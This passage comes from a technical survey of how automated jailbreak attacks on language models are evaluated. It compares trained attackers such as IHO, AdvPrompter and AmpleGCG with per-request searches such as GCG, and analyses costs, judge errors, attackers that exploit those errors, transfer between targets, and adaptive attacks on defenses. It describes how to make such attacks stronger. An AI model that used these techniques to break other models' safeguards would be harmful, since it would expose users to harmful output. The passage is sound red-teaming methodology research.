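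On held-out requests, 512 is the correct marginal cost, because IHO made no training queries on them. The full cost depends on how many requests share the training:

| Held-out requests | Training responses per request | Total with 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2,304 | 2,816 |
| 100 | 922 | 1,434 |
| 1,000 | 92 | 604 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 521 |

Averaged over the 40 requests in the published test, IHO used more than five times the stated budget per request. An evaluator who downloads the finished attacker needs only the budget for running it, but one who has to train an attacker for a new target needs the budget for training as well.

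Training an attacker can reduce the total number of queries if it is then used on enough requests. In Limbach and colleagues' efficiency comparison, IHO needed 11 attempts per request to reach a 30% success rate and Inpainting needed 252. IHO therefore saves 241 queries per request, which offsets its 92,160 training queries after about 382 requests. This comparison can't be made at a success rate that Inpainting never reaches, but training is still worthwhile there if the evaluator needs the stronger attack.

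### What the efficiency ranking leaves out

The same comparison estimates computation by multiplying the floating-point operations needed to write one prompt by the number of prompts needed for a 30% success rate. GCG and IHO share first place overall, but the calculation excludes GCG's optimization and IHO's training.

Their formula for an ordinary language model is two operations per parameter per token. A GCG search that tests 256,000 strings on an 8B-parameter target, at about 100 tokens per evaluation, therefore takes about 4 × 10^17 operations to produce a finished prompt. For IHO, writing the training prompts alone takes 3.3 × 10^16 operations per training request.

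The cost figures for PAIR+ and Jailbreak-R1, by contrast, seem too high. Limbach and colleagues multiply the cost of each prompt by 75, the number of denoising steps in Inpainting. Neither attacker is a diffusion model, and the formula already counts all their input and output tokens.

| Attack | Published operations | Revised operations | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Below 10^14 | About 4 × 10^17 | Adds the search |
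| IHO | 2.4 × 10^14 | 3.3 × 10^16 | Adds writing the training prompts, shared by 60 requests |
| Inpainting | 2.2 × 10^16 | 2.2 × 10^16 | None |
| PAIR+ | 9.2 × 10^16 | 1.2 × 10^15 | Removes the factor of 75 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 1.6 × 10^16 | 2.1 × 10^14 | Removes the factor of 75 |

In the revised figures, GCG moves from using the least compute to using the most, and IHO uses more than Inpainting. If 1,000 requests shared IHO's training prompts, IHO's compute would fall to about 2.2 × 10^15 operations, a tenth of Inpainting's. The revised figures are too incomplete to rank the methods because they still exclude the compute for the target's responses, the judge, the weight updates in IHO's training and all of Jailbreak-R1's training. They do show that the order depends strongly on what the evaluator counts.

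### How small judge errors become large ones

As the previous section showed, a judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses can produce false successes on 40% of requests at 512 attempts. To keep that share below 5%, the judge would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless response in 10,000. An evaluator would have to check about 30,000 harmless responses without finding an error to be 95% confident that the judge is that accurate.

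*Precision*, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful, is easier to measure. It depends on the target as well as the judge. Suppose a robust target gives five harmful responses in 10,000 attempts. If the judge catches all five and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it adds about ten false successes, and precision is about 33%. On a weak target that gives 1,000 harmful responses, the same judge has a precision of about 99%. False successes therefore distort results most on the targets that resist attacks best.

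### What human graders found

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected human labels for 6,642 responses from attack experiments. The experiments used 100 HarmBench requests, four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and five attacks: plain requests with repeated sampling, GCG, REINFORCE-GCG, PAIR and Best-of-N.

The StrongREJECT judge first scored every response, and people labeled only those it scored above 0.5. They rated these from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted 3 or more as harmful. They graded the model's willingness to comply, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. The researchers labeled 2,370 responses themselves and hired outside labelers for the rest. The researchers reviewed 90 of the outside assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

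The paper reports 1,437 harmful responses (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total. The counts are probably correct and the percentages swapped. Schwinn and colleagues also report that the number of responses falls steadily from level 1 to level 5, which would put at least 40% of them in levels 1 and 2. If the counts are correct, people found only about 22% of the flagged responses harmful.

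Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges on a subset of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful according to the human labels. On average, these judges did only slightly better than a coin flip. StrongREJECT had already flagged all of these responses as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that any judge classifies easily. The same judges would be much more accurate on all responses from an attack, but their low accuracy on flagged responses matters because reported successes come from those responses.

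The study can't show how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labeled the responses that scored below 0.5.

Limbach and colleagues ran a smaller check of their own results. One author labeled up to 100 responses that had scored above 0.8 for each combination of attack and target, without knowing which attack or target had produced them. Inpainting against the Circuit Breakers version of Llama 3 8B produced only 65 such responses, so the annotator read them all. The success rate for that combination was 36.7% by the judge's scores and 11.7% by the human labels, which match 22 and 7 of the 60 training requests. The paper's claim that judges can overestimate success by up to 213% comes from this difference.

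Because there was only one annotator, it is unknown how often another person would have disagreed. But the finding doesn't depend on a few borderline labels. If a second annotator had accepted five more requests, the human rate would have been 20%, and the judge would still have overestimated it by more than 80%.

The human check used 128 attempts per request and had a judge-based rate of 36.7%, which is higher than the 32% in the main results for 512 attempts. This difference is unexplained. More attempts from the same run could not lower the rate, so the two figures must come from different runs or settings.

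### How attackers exploit the judge

Schwinn and colleagues distinguish two ways an attack can benefit from judge errors. Sampling many responses gives the judge more chances to make a mistake, which they call implicit judge hacking. An attack that optimizes the judge's score can also learn what causes the mistakes, which they call explicit judge hacking. Both can happen without the attack's designers intending it.

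Per-request searches can benefit from repeated sampling, as Best-of-N does, and from optimizing the judge's scores, as REINFORCE-GCG does. Standard PAIR relies on the judge's verdicts during its search, so the judge's errors can affect it too, although Schwinn and colleagues class PAIR as independent of the judge.

One weakness in the judge can affect a trained attacker's results on many requests. If a prompt for one request draws a kind of answer that the judge overrates, training makes similar prompts more likely on other requests. Requests with few real successes are especially vulnerable. When none of IHO's prompts for a request works, any that still pass its minimum score for preferred examples do so because the judge made an error or the answer was partly harmful, and the attacker learns from them.

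A judge's scoring errors on the two kinds of attack may not cancel when an evaluator subtracts one success rate from the other. Adding a second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. The evaluator should have people label a random sample of the successes the judge reports for each attack on each target, since the judge's precision on one pair may not hold for another.

### Correcting a score with human labels

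Schwinn and colleagues correct a success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision. If precision is 30%, a reported rate of 60% becomes 18%. This treats a request with one flagged response the same as a request with ten. Limbach and colleagues take the number of flagged responses into account and estimate the corrected rate over B requests as

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_b \left[1-(1-\hat p)^{K_b}\right]$$

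where $\hat p$ is the estimated precision and $K_b$ is the number of flagged responses to request b. At 30% precision, a request with one flagged response counts as 0.30 of a success and a request with ten as 0.97.

The formula assumes judge errors are independent. If a trained attacker repeats one pattern and the judge misclassifies it every time, ten flagged responses are no better evidence than one, and the corrected rate is too high. Limbach and colleagues acknowledge that errors may be correlated and that precision may differ between requests. After the correction, IHO still did better than Inpainting on the targets they checked.

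The precision estimate is also uncertain. If 30 of 100 labeled responses are harmful, the 95% interval for precision runs from 22% to 40%. A request with three flagged responses then counts as between 0.52 and 0.78 of a success. For requests with only a few flagged responses, labeling all of them is simpler and avoids the independence assumption.

### Changing the judge or the threshold

The AdvPrompter results show that a change of judge can reorder attacks. Paulus and colleagues first counted a response as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. They then rescored some tests with StrongREJECT and concluded that the order of the methods stayed the same. That is true for ten attempts but not for one. These are their results on test requests against Mistral-7B, a 2023 model:

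| Attack | Refusal phrases, 1 attempt | StrongREJECT, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPrompter | 54.3% | 35.1% |
| AutoDAN, universal string | 51.9% | 23.4% |
| GCG, universal string | 46.2% | 41.4% |

GCG moves from last place in the first column to first place in the second. The second column reports average scores instead of the share above a threshold, so the drop in each row reflects two changes. A reader would still use the order within each column to choose the strongest attack.

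Thresholds can have an equally large effect with the same judge. Limbach and colleagues report success on the training requests for the Circuit Breakers model at two thresholds:

| Attack | Score above 0.5 | Score above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 55% | 5% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 50% | 13% |
| Inpainting | 83% | 32% |
| IHO | 100% | 62% |

Best-of-N is ahead of Jailbreak-R1 at a threshold of 0.5 and behind it at 0.8, but these differences are small for a sample of 60 requests. IHO's lead over Inpainting grows from 17 points at 0.5 to 30 points at 0.8, partly because IHO cannot exceed 100%, which limits its lead at the lower threshold.

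The threshold also explains most of a difference between two papers' results. Lüdke and colleagues reported that Inpainting broke the Circuit Breakers model on 100% of requests. In later tests by Limbach and colleagues, it succeeded on 83% of training requests and 85% of held-out requests at a threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.8 lowered those rates to 32% and 25%, with the same attack and the same responses.

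About 15 points still separate the original 100% from the later result at a threshold of 0.5. IHO broke every request in both sets at that threshold, so impossible requests do not explain the gap. Limbach and colleagues kept the original Inpainting settings but ran the attack with the code error corrected. They do not report a comparison of the old and new code on the same requests with the same number of attempts, so the effect of the error is unknown.

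Raising the threshold reduces false successes but does not remove them. All the responses in Limbach and colleagues' human check had scored above 0.8, yet most of the requests that Inpainting had supposedly broken still failed the check. A high threshold also discards harmful responses that the judge scored too low. Evaluators should therefore report results at several thresholds and label a sample of responses on both sides of the threshold they use for the main result.

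Limbach and colleagues also propose EVUS, a measure without a threshold. It is the expected highest judge score among n attempts, averaged over all requests and every n up to the full budget. On the Circuit Breakers training requests, EVUS is 0.57 for Inpainting and 0.79 for IHO.

EVUS accounts for how severe the responses are and how quickly an attack succeeds, but it gives partial answers a lot of weight. In one of the paper's examples, four responses that each score 0.49 have an EVUS of 0.49, while one response scoring 0.51 and three scoring 0 have an EVUS of 0.32. At a threshold of 0.5, only the second set counts as a success. EVUS is also sensitive to judge errors. If a judge gives 0.1% of harmless responses a score of 1 and the rest 0, a perfectly safe target has an expected EVUS of about 0.22 at 512 attempts.

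### How much 40 or 60 requests can show

Even with a perfect judge, a success rate on a small benchmark is only an estimate of the rate on similar requests. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated with Wilson's method, which works better than the usual formula near 0% and 100%.

| Measured rate | 40 requests | 60 requests | 100 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0–9% | 0–6% | 0–4% | 0–1% |
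| 50% | 35–65% | 38–62% | 40–60% | 45–55% |
| 90% | 77–96% | 80–95% | 83–94% | 87–93% |

An attack that fails on all 40 requests could still succeed on almost one in ten similar ones. More attempts on the same requests give a better estimate of the success chance on each, but only more requests show how much that chance varies across the kind of harm the benchmark represents.

IHO's success rate is 62% on the Circuit Breakers training requests (interval 49% to 73%) and 72% on the held-out requests (57% to 84%). These intervals overlap so much that the results give no good evidence of a difference between the two sets. Inpainting's success rate on the training requests is 32% (21% to 44%), so IHO's lead there is too large to be explained by the choice of requests alone. The human-checked rate is 11.7% (6% to 22%).

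When two attacks run on the same requests, comparing them only on the requests that one breaks and the other doesn't is more sensitive. Suppose attack A breaks six more of 60 requests than attack B. If A breaks six that B misses and B breaks none that A misses, the chance of a difference at least this large between equally strong attacks is about 3%. If A breaks ten that B misses and B breaks four that A misses, the chance is about 18%. The success rates differ by ten percentage points in both cases, so evaluators should publish the outcome for each request along with the averages.

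If the attacks run on different requests, the evaluator needs about 385 requests per attack to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 50% and 60%. JailbreakBench has only 100 requests, and the HarmBench test set has 400.

These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of requests. A second training run could produce a stronger or weaker attacker, and a biased judge would shift the whole interval. An evaluator can account for variation between training runs by training several attackers, but adding requests will not correct the judge's bias.

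## How large the difference is in published experiments

In 2024, Paulus and colleagues compared their trained attacker, AdvPrompter, with separate searches for each request. On Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, GCG searches succeeded on 99.1% of requests. AdvPrompter succeeded on 33.4% of held-out requests with one attempt and 87.5% with ten, so it seems to fall short of GCG by about 66 and 12 percentage points, respectively. Both gaps have several causes, which the paper's other results help to separate.

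### AdvPrompter and separate searches

Paulus and colleagues ran the separate searches only on the training requests, although they could have searched on the test requests too, since a search needs no earlier training. The fair comparison is therefore with the trained attacker's success on the training requests. The table gives success rates in percent for one attempt per search, and for one and ten attempts by the trained attacker.

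| Target | GCG search | AutoDAN search | Trained attacker, training requests | Trained attacker, held-out requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 99.1 | 92.7 | 56.7 / 93.3 | 33.4 / 87.5 |
| Vicuna-13B | 95.4 | 80.3 | 48.7 / 81.1 | 19.5 / 67.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 100 | 91.2 | 69.6 / 97.1 | 54.3 / 96.1 |
| Falcon-7B | 100 | 100 | 83.7 / 99.7 | 78.8 / 98.1 |
| Pythia-12B | 100 | 100 | 89.5 / 100 | 80.3 / 100 |
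| Llama-2-7B | 23.7 | 20.9 | 8.0 / 17.6 | 1.0 / 7.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, warm start | 23.7 | 20.9 | 23.4 / 48.4 | 12.5 / 46.1 |

On Vicuna-7B with one attempt, the trained attacker scores 42 points lower than GCG on the same requests, and another 23 points lower on requests it has not seen. Averaged over the six targets, without the warm start, the gaps are 27 and 15 points.

The 15-point difference is an estimate of the generalization gap. The gap shrinks to 5 points with ten attempts. On Llama-2-7B, however, it grows from 7 to 10 points, because with one attempt the attacker fails on nearly every request in both sets.

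GCG can produce gibberish, while AdvPrompter's training penalizes unnatural text, so the 27-point difference between them is not the amortization gap. AutoDAN, the gradient-guided search for readable text, is a closer match to AdvPrompter, which scores 21 points lower than AutoDAN on average.

Some of that shortfall comes from poor training. On Pythia-12B, a single AutoDAN string succeeded on 94.5% of the training requests, while the trained attacker succeeded on 89.5%. By writing that string every time, the attacker could have closed at least 5 points of its 10.5-point gap with the separate searches, assuming that its readability penalty would permit the string. On held-out requests against Vicuna-7B, the universal AutoDAN string succeeded on 63.2% with one attempt, almost twice the trained attacker's rate.

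On Llama-2-7B, which method looks stronger depends on how the attacker was trained. With ten attempts per training request, the attacker trained from scratch scored 6 points lower than GCG did with one attempt, while the warm-started attacker scored 25 points higher. With one attempt each, the warm-started attacker and GCG scored about the same.

The warm-started attacker's 25-point lead depends on giving the search only one attempt. A GCG run also produces other strings that work, so a search that tried its ten best strings might do as well.

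A better start helped less on Vicuna-13B. It raised the trained attacker's one-attempt success rate on training requests from 48.7% to 59.6%, still far below GCG's 95.4%.

In all these figures, a response counts as a success if it contains no refusal phrase, and the later rescoring with StrongREJECT did not include the separate searches. The models are also old. The table is good evidence that the number of attempts and the training recipe matter, but it does not show how large the gap would be for a current model.

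### AmpleGCG and the search it imitates

AmpleGCG's results seem to show the opposite. Liao and Sun tested it on 100 held-out requests against Llama-2-7B-Chat, and it succeeded on 99% with 200 strings per request. Separate GCG searches succeeded on 1% when Liao and Sun tried only the lowest-loss string from each search, and on 16% when they tried all of the roughly 192,000 strings each search produced.

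Part of this lead comes from the choice of test requests. Liao and Sun included 56 of the 100 because separate searches had already failed on them, so those searches could not have scored above 44%. The other 44 requests give a fairer comparison. The searches succeeded on 16 of them (36%), and AmpleGCG with 100 strings succeeded on 39 (89%). With 100 strings, AmpleGCG therefore leads by 53 points on these requests, compared with 77 on the full set.

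Even the 36% looks too low, because the same kind of search had broken 71% of the requests that Liao and Sun used to collect training data. The difference is too large to be chance, so either the 44 requests were harder or the searches ran under different conditions.

The results for universal strings also contain an error. The paper reports that 257 universal strings broke 94% of the full test set but only 45 of the 56 difficult requests. Even if they broke all the other requests, the total would be 89%. AmpleGCG's lead over universal strings is therefore at least 10 points if the figure for difficult requests is right, and 5 points if the 94% is right.

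The comparison therefore does not show how a well-run search would have done on a random sample of requests.

### IHO and weak searches

The IHO results from 2026 cover newer models and more defenses. The table gives the success rates that Limbach and colleagues report on 40 held-out requests, with 512 attempts and a threshold of 0.8. PAIR+ is the version of PAIR with 512 first prompts and no revisions. The detector is a separate model that replaces harmful responses with a refusal. GCG cannot run against the detector because GCG needs gradients through the whole system. The last two targets had adversarial training, in which developers train a model to resist deliberately altered inputs or internal states.

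| Target | GCG | PAIR+ | Best-of-N | Jailbreak-R1 | Inpainting | IHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80% | 65% | 57% | 78% | 53% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82% | 85% | 60% | 88% | 68% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with detector | – | 23% | 12% | 55% | 30% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60% | 40% | 72% | 68% | 50% | 80% |
| Circuit Breakers | 0% | 12% | 12% | 17% | 25% | 72% |
| Circuit Breakers with detector | – | 0% | 7% | 10% | 20% | 57% |
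| Llama 3 8B, latent adversarial training | 10% | 12% | 0% | 38% | 23% | 45% |
| Llama 2 7B, continuous adversarial training | 0% | 17% | 0% | 45% | 23% | 53% |

IHO has the highest success rate on every target. On the Circuit Breakers model, it succeeds on 72% of requests it was not trained on, while PAIR+ succeeds on 12% and GCG on none.

As in the earlier comparison on training requests, this lead shows that the searches were weak. Sharing one attacker across requests may still make attacks less effective. A perfect search with the same permitted prompts and judge would score at least 72% here, and Adversarial Reasoning and a longer run of Best-of-N also did far better than GCG against this model. GCG's 0% therefore doesn't show how much stronger IHO might be if it trained on each request alone.

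Limbach and colleagues describe IHO's results on the training requests as those of an "adapting" attack, but these results also come from a single attacker per target, shared across requests. They therefore measured S (seen requests) and U (unseen requests) but not F (attackers trained on one request each), so the amortization gap F − S is unknown.

They did train attackers on single requests to choose settings, but F cannot be calculated from those runs. The runs lasted one cycle, and their average EVUS, the measure without a threshold, was about 0.53 over 128 attempts. The shared attackers trained for up to six cycles and had EVUS scores of 0.74 to 0.92 over 512 attempts. The two sets of scores are not comparable because EVUS rises with the number of attempts.

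At a threshold of 0.5, the shared attackers broke at least 98% of the training requests on every target with 512 attempts. F cannot exceed 100%, so the measured amortization gap in this setting is at most 2 points. Any larger loss from sharing would have to appear with fewer attempts or in how harmful the responses are.

### Were the held-out requests easier?

IHO did better on held-out requests than on training requests for six of the eight targets. Limbach and colleagues attribute this partly to the held-out requests being easier.

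The paper's own results suggest that the held-out requests were slightly easier. Averaged over the targets, five of the seven other attacks scored 2 to 4 points higher on the held-out requests, and the remaining two, Inpainting and AmpleGCG, scored about the same on both sets. IHO scored 6 points higher, so easier requests could account for some of its improvement but probably not all of it.

Chance could account for the rest of the generalization gap. If IHO were equally likely to succeed on requests from either set, a gap at least as large as the 10 points measured on the Circuit Breakers model would occur about a quarter of the time. Before any correction for difficulty, the 95% interval for that gap runs from about −29 to +8 points.

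On the two models with adversarial training, IHO did 10 and 4 points worse on held-out requests than on training requests. Inpainting, which uses the same original attacker without training it on any requests, did 6 and 11 points better on the held-out requests. Correcting for difficulty with Inpainting would give generalization gaps of 16 and 15 points, compared with the −17 points calculated earlier for the Circuit Breakers model. With so few requests, each corrected gap has a standard error of roughly 13 points, so these opposite results may be only noise.

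The experiment therefore shows that IHO's success carries over to new requests of familiar kinds, but it does not rule out some loss. IHO's 512 attempts may hide such a loss, since AdvPrompter's generalization gap averaged 15 points with one attempt and only 5 with ten. The trained PAIR attacker did show a loss in its average harm.

A tiny training set makes the generalization gap hard to measure, even with a larger test set. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trained a new attacker against each combination of target and defense, using 15 requests for training and 85 for testing. Training a new attacker each time removes the transfer gap, and 85 requests give a fairly precise U. But if S is around 50%, its 95% interval extends about 23 points in each direction, so only a very large generalization gap would be detectable.

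### One attacker with and without training on each request

To measure the amortization gap, an evaluator has to run the same kind of attacker in both modes. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. For each request, the attacker writes a group of prompts, and automated judges score the target's responses. One training step then makes the highest-scoring prompts more likely, and the updated attacker writes the next group. After 120 prompts, the attacker returns to its original weights for the next request.

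The control is the same attacker with fixed weights and 120 attempts. The trained attacker's 120 attempts include the prompts it writes while still learning, so both versions send the target the same number of prompts.

Hu and colleagues applied the method to an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B model and to Jailbreak-R1, a published attacker already trained on the same Qwen model. The table gives success rates on HarmBench's standard requests.

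| Target | Ordinary model, fixed | Ordinary model, trained on each request | Jailbreak-R1, fixed | Jailbreak-R1, trained further on each request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 49.0% | 66.0% | 64.5% | 77.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27.5% | 47.5% | 47.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.0% | 71.5% | 75.5% | 92.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27.0% | 44.0% | 58.5% | 76.5% |
| Average | 38% | 57% | 61% | 79% |

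Fixed Jailbreak-R1 did slightly better on average than an ordinary model that trained on each request separately. Most of that lead came from results on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On Llama 3 8B and gpt-oss-20b, the two were within two points of each other. An evaluator who compared only these two attackers would conclude that a trained attacker is no worse than per-request search.

But when Jailbreak-R1 itself trained on each request, its average success rate rose from 61% to 79%, with gains of 12.5 to 23 points on every target. The fixed attacker had therefore missed at least 18 points on average, by the judge's count. Training the ordinary model on each request did not reveal this shortfall because 120 attempts are few for an attacker learning from scratch, while Jailbreak-R1 had already been trained, which the budget does not include.

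These 18 points are a measured loss from using a fixed attacker, but they include more than the amortization gap. Hu and colleagues did not retrain Jailbreak-R1 for the four targets before testing it, so training it on a request also lets it adapt to the target. If its earlier training did not include the request, the improvement also includes the generalization gap.

To help separate these losses, the evaluator could add a control by training Jailbreak-R1 on other requests against the same target, then fixing its weights before testing. If this recovered most of the 18 points, the main problem would be the change of target, and one attacker per target would be enough. If it recovered little, the attacker would need training on the individual requests.

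Some of the improvement may also come from judge errors, because the reward includes the confidence of the HarmBench classifier, and the same classifier helps decide whether an attack succeeded.

The experiment also included PAIR and TAP, two searches that give the attacker feedback as text and leave its weights unchanged. TAP extends PAIR to a branching search. PAIR succeeded on 14% of requests on average and TAP on 15%, while independent sampling from the same attackers succeeded on 56%. In five of 24 cases, PAIR or TAP with 120 attempts did worse than a single attempt without them, which suggests that these searches worked badly in this setting. If Hu and colleagues had used PAIR as their only per-request method, fixed Jailbreak-R1 would have appeared 48 points stronger than per-request search. Compared with their own per-request method, the same fixed attacker was 18 points weaker.

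### Attackers used on other targets

Some of the largest losses in these experiments occur when an evaluator uses an attacker on a target that the attacker was not trained on. AmpleGCG's results changed the most.

In 2024, Liao and Sun reported that an AmpleGCG attacker trained on strings for Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded on an average of 72% of requests against Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained another on strings found against four open models and tested it on 50 requests, trying 400 strings per request. It succeeded on 80% of the requests against the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, 98% against the January 2024 version and 12% against GPT-4.

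In the 2026 rerun by Limbach and colleagues, AmpleGCG's best result on held-out requests was 25%, and it failed on every request for six of the eight targets.

Part of the fall comes from the stricter threshold. On Qwen2.5-7B, AmpleGCG succeeded on 62% of held-out requests at a threshold of 0.5 and on 25% at 0.8. But on the five targets with a defense, it never exceeded 12% even at 0.5. It succeeded on no requests against one of these, a Llama 2 7B model with adversarial training, although it had learned to attack a closely related model.

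The 2026 targets included none of the models that Liao and Sun tested. Running AmpleGCG on the original Llama-2-7B-Chat would have shown whether the new code could reproduce the old success rates. Without that check, a fault in the set-up remains possible, though the result on Qwen2.5-7B shows that the attacker worked at least partly.

On the undefended targets, GCG, the search that AmpleGCG imitates, succeeded on 80% of held-out requests against Qwen2.5-32B, 82% against Qwen2.5-7B and 60% against Llama 3 8B. AmpleGCG succeeded on 7%, 25% and 0%, which is 57 to 73 points lower. GCG could adapt to each target using its weights, and it used far more computation. Still, an evaluator who ran only AmpleGCG would have reported that Llama 3 8B resisted every attack, when a search from 2023 succeeded on more than half of the requests.

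IHO transfers better, but it also becomes less effective when transferred between targets of unequal robustness, in either direction. Limbach and colleagues suggest that attackers trained on robust models do worse on weaker ones because they learned to get around defenses the weaker models lack.

They also report that transferred IHO attackers matched or beat every other attack they tested. A transferred attacker could do this and still be much weaker than one trained on the target model. On the Circuit Breakers model, the best other attack succeeded on 25% of held-out requests, and the IHO attacker trained on that model succeeded on 72%. A transferred attacker that succeeded on 25% would match the best other attack but score 47 percentage points below the attacker trained on that model.

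GLM-5.3-Flash, the commercial model behind a content filter, is a counterexample to the usual pattern. With 128 attempts per request, the success rates were:

| Attack on GLM-5.3-Flash | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-R1, published version | 22.5% |
| Inpainting, no attack training | 27.5% |
| IHO trained on GLM-5.3-Flash | 85.0% |
| IHO trained on Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5% |

IHO trained on a different model beat Inpainting by 65 points, and training it on the actual target gave no further improvement. A transferred attacker can therefore still be effective, even against a system with an undisclosed defense. But Jailbreak-R1, also trained on a different model, reached only 22.5%, so an evaluator cannot assume that every strong attacker will transfer.

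Transfer can fail even when the new target is only an updated version of the old one. Paulus and colleagues used AdvPrompter to write 2,000 attack prompts and trained the target to refuse them. With one attempt per validation request, the original attacker's success rate then fell from 43.3% to 0.9% against Vicuna-7B and from 58.7% to 0.0% against Mistral-7B. With six attempts, the rates after training were still only 3.8% and 1.9%.

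Further training against the updated models brought the attacker's success back to roughly a third of its rate against the original models, which would be about 14% for Vicuna-7B and 20% for Mistral-7B. The updated models were more robust than the originals, but testing them with the old attacker had made them look almost immune. This is an extreme case because the developers had trained the models on that attacker's own prompts, but it is realistic, since developers often use the attacks they have found to improve a model and then have to test it again.

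### Attacks fitted to each defense

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, studied the same problem across 12 published defenses. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense, assumed the attacker had plenty of computation, and achieved success rates above 90% against most of the defenses. They also checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out automated scoring errors.

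Their methods included gradient-guided search, a search in which a language model suggested changes to earlier prompts, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defense, they chose the method they expected to work best.

Two of the defenses protect against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defenses, but the adapted search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Another defense, RPO, adds a protective prompt that its developers optimized against known jailbreaks. Against RPO, the learned attacker succeeded on 98% of HarmBench requests and the gradient-guided search on 96%.

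These differences are larger than almost any in the comparisons above, but they do not measure a transfer gap. Nasr and colleagues fitted the attack to the defense, but they also changed the attack method and the amount of computation, so any of the three may have contributed. They warn that their rates are not necessarily comparable between defenses, because they followed each original paper's evaluation procedure.

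The results also do not measure the effect of sharing one attacker across requests. The learned attacker is a language model that proposes prompts, receives their scores and updates its weights. The general description of this method does not specify whether the updated weights carry over from one request to the next, so the 98% against RPO could be a result for either one shared attacker or separate attackers trained on single requests. Even if this were clear, rates of 98% and 96% are so close to 100% that they could hardly show a difference between the two approaches.

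## Starting the per-request search from a trained attacker

The strongest attacker in Hu and colleagues' experiment was trained on many requests and then trained further on each one. An evaluator can do something similar with other attackers by starting a short search from the trained attacker's proposal. Researchers in variational inference tested this compromise in 2018 and showed how much of the loss a few search steps can recover.

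### Semi-amortized inference

Kim, Wiseman and colleagues (2018), in *Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders*, start from the distribution that a trained network outputs for a data point x. They improve its parameters, $\lambda_0$, with K steps of gradient ascent:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k + \alpha \nabla_\lambda \mathcal{L}(\lambda_k; x)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the lower bound on the log-probability of x, and α is the step size.

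The network learns to output starting points that lead to good results after refinement. To train it, Kim and colleagues work out how the final bound depends on $\lambda_0$. For a single step, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\lambda_0} = (I + \alpha H)\,\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\lambda_1}$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the bound at $\lambda_0$. The term αH is there because moving the starting point also changes the gradient step that follows.

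Earlier hybrids trained the network differently. *Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference* (2019) describes one that trains the network as if its output would not be refined. Kim and colleagues describe another that trains the network to produce output closer to the refined result. AdvPrompter's training resembles the second, because the attacker learns to imitate the strings that its own search finds.

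Kim and colleagues tested their method on short artificial sequences from a known, fixed generator. Lower scores are better:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Network alone | 21.77 |
| 20 steps from a random start | 22.33 |
| 20 steps from the network's output | 20.13 |
| Estimated true value | 19.63 |

The network alone is 2.14 above the true value, and the combined method removes 1.64 of that. Some of the 2.14 may be approximation gap, which refinement cannot remove, so the combined method closed at least 77% of the amortization gap if the estimate of the true value is accurate. However, the two networks were trained differently, so the improvement is not just the effect of adding 20 steps to the first one.

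The search from a random start did worse than the network with no search. An evaluator who used such a short search as the benchmark would have concluded that amortization caused no loss in performance.

Training for the refined result can also make the network rely on refinement and output poor starting points, as Kim and colleagues found when they didn't limit the size of the gradients. An attacker trained this way could do poorly on its own and still be useful for starting a search, so evaluators should report its success both before and after refinement.

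### Letting the attacker propose each token

Paulus and colleagues used AdvPrompter to speed up AutoDAN, the gradient-guided search for readable text. AutoDAN builds a string one token at a time. For each token, it uses the target's gradients to select 512 candidates and computes the loss for each. It repeats this about four times, so each token takes about 2,048 loss computations.

In the faster version, AdvPrompter suggests the candidates. About 48 candidates and one or two rounds are enough, so each token takes 48 to 96 loss computations. The attacker uses the same weights for every request, but the target's loss on that request determines which tokens go into the string.

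This version was about ten times as fast as the original and succeeded about as often or more often. Paulus and colleagues tested it against Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B and measured running times on 20 requests against Vicuna-7B. The original AutoDAN succeeded on more than 90% of training requests against both models, so the main benefit was speed. With a tenfold speedup, the time saved would equal AdvPrompter's training time after about 47 requests.

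With one attempt on Vicuna-7B, AdvPrompter alone did much worse than AutoDAN. The search seems to make up most of that difference, which suggests that AdvPrompter often proposes good tokens but does not reliably choose them. However, ten attempts by AdvPrompter alone matched AutoDAN's success rate and took at most 20 seconds, so an evaluator could have got the same result on this target by drawing more samples.

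At every step, the search can also use only the tokens that AdvPrompter suggests, even if another token would lower the loss more.

### Starting from a stored string

LeVi, Himelstein and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Attack Initializations as Extractors of Compliance Directions*, prepare a small set of strings and start each new GCG search from one of them. They call the method compliance-refusal initialization. It works as follows:

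1. Sort 25 training requests into K groups of equal size, according to how similar their wording is.
2. For each group, use GCG to find one string that works on the whole group.
3. For a new request, compute the loss of all K strings and choose the lowest.
4. Run GCG from that string for up to 500 steps.

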